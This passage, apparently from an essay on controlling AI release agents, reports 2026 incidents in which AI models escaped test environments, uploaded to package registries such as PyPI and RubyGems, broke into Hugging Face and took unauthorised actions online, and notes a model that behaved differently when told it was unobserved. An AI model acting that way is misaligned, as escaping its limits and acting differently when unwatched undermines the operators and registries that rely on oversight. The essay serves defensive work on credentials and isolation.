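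Complete records don't help if nobody reads them. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August. It began looking only after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to read the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access.

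RubyGems waited four months for an explanation of the May uploads. Willison argues that OpenAI either couldn't find the attack in its own logs or knew about it and didn't tell RubyGems, and he considers both possibilities bad. After the wiki incident, OpenAI said that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. A registry can't explain the behaviour itself, because it sees only accounts and files, while the agent's operator holds the transcript.

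The transcript also shows what an agent did more reliably than why it did it. Anthropic had Mythos 5's full reasoning in July and still drew a conclusion it later withdrew. In follow-up tests, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told they were private, compared with 13% otherwise. An investigator at the date library should start with the agent's actions and treat its explanations as claims that need checking.

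### Whether release control failed at all

A sceptic who accepts all of this can still object that the incidents concern test environments, not release pipelines. Mythos 5 reached PyPI because somebody had left a connection open, and Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. PyPI and RubyGems let anyone register and upload a new package, so there was no release control to fail. On this view, the remedy is to isolate the test environments properly, and Ines has little to learn from the incidents.

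The sceptic is right that neither incident shows an agent getting past a maintainer's approval or releasing a malicious version of somebody's existing package.

An agent can also misuse a connection it is supposed to have. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so no barrier had failed. This model, too, was running without its usual cyber safeguards, which limits the comparison with a commercial product.

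A release agent is in that position every day. Ines can block its access to most of the internet, but a workflow that publishes to npm has to reach npm. The RubyGems agents apparently used a registry to reach other sites, so even a short list of permitted addresses may allow more than its author expects. A credential that only allows staging would still stop a direct release, whether the agent has misunderstood its task, convinced itself that an exception is justified or run out of other things to try.
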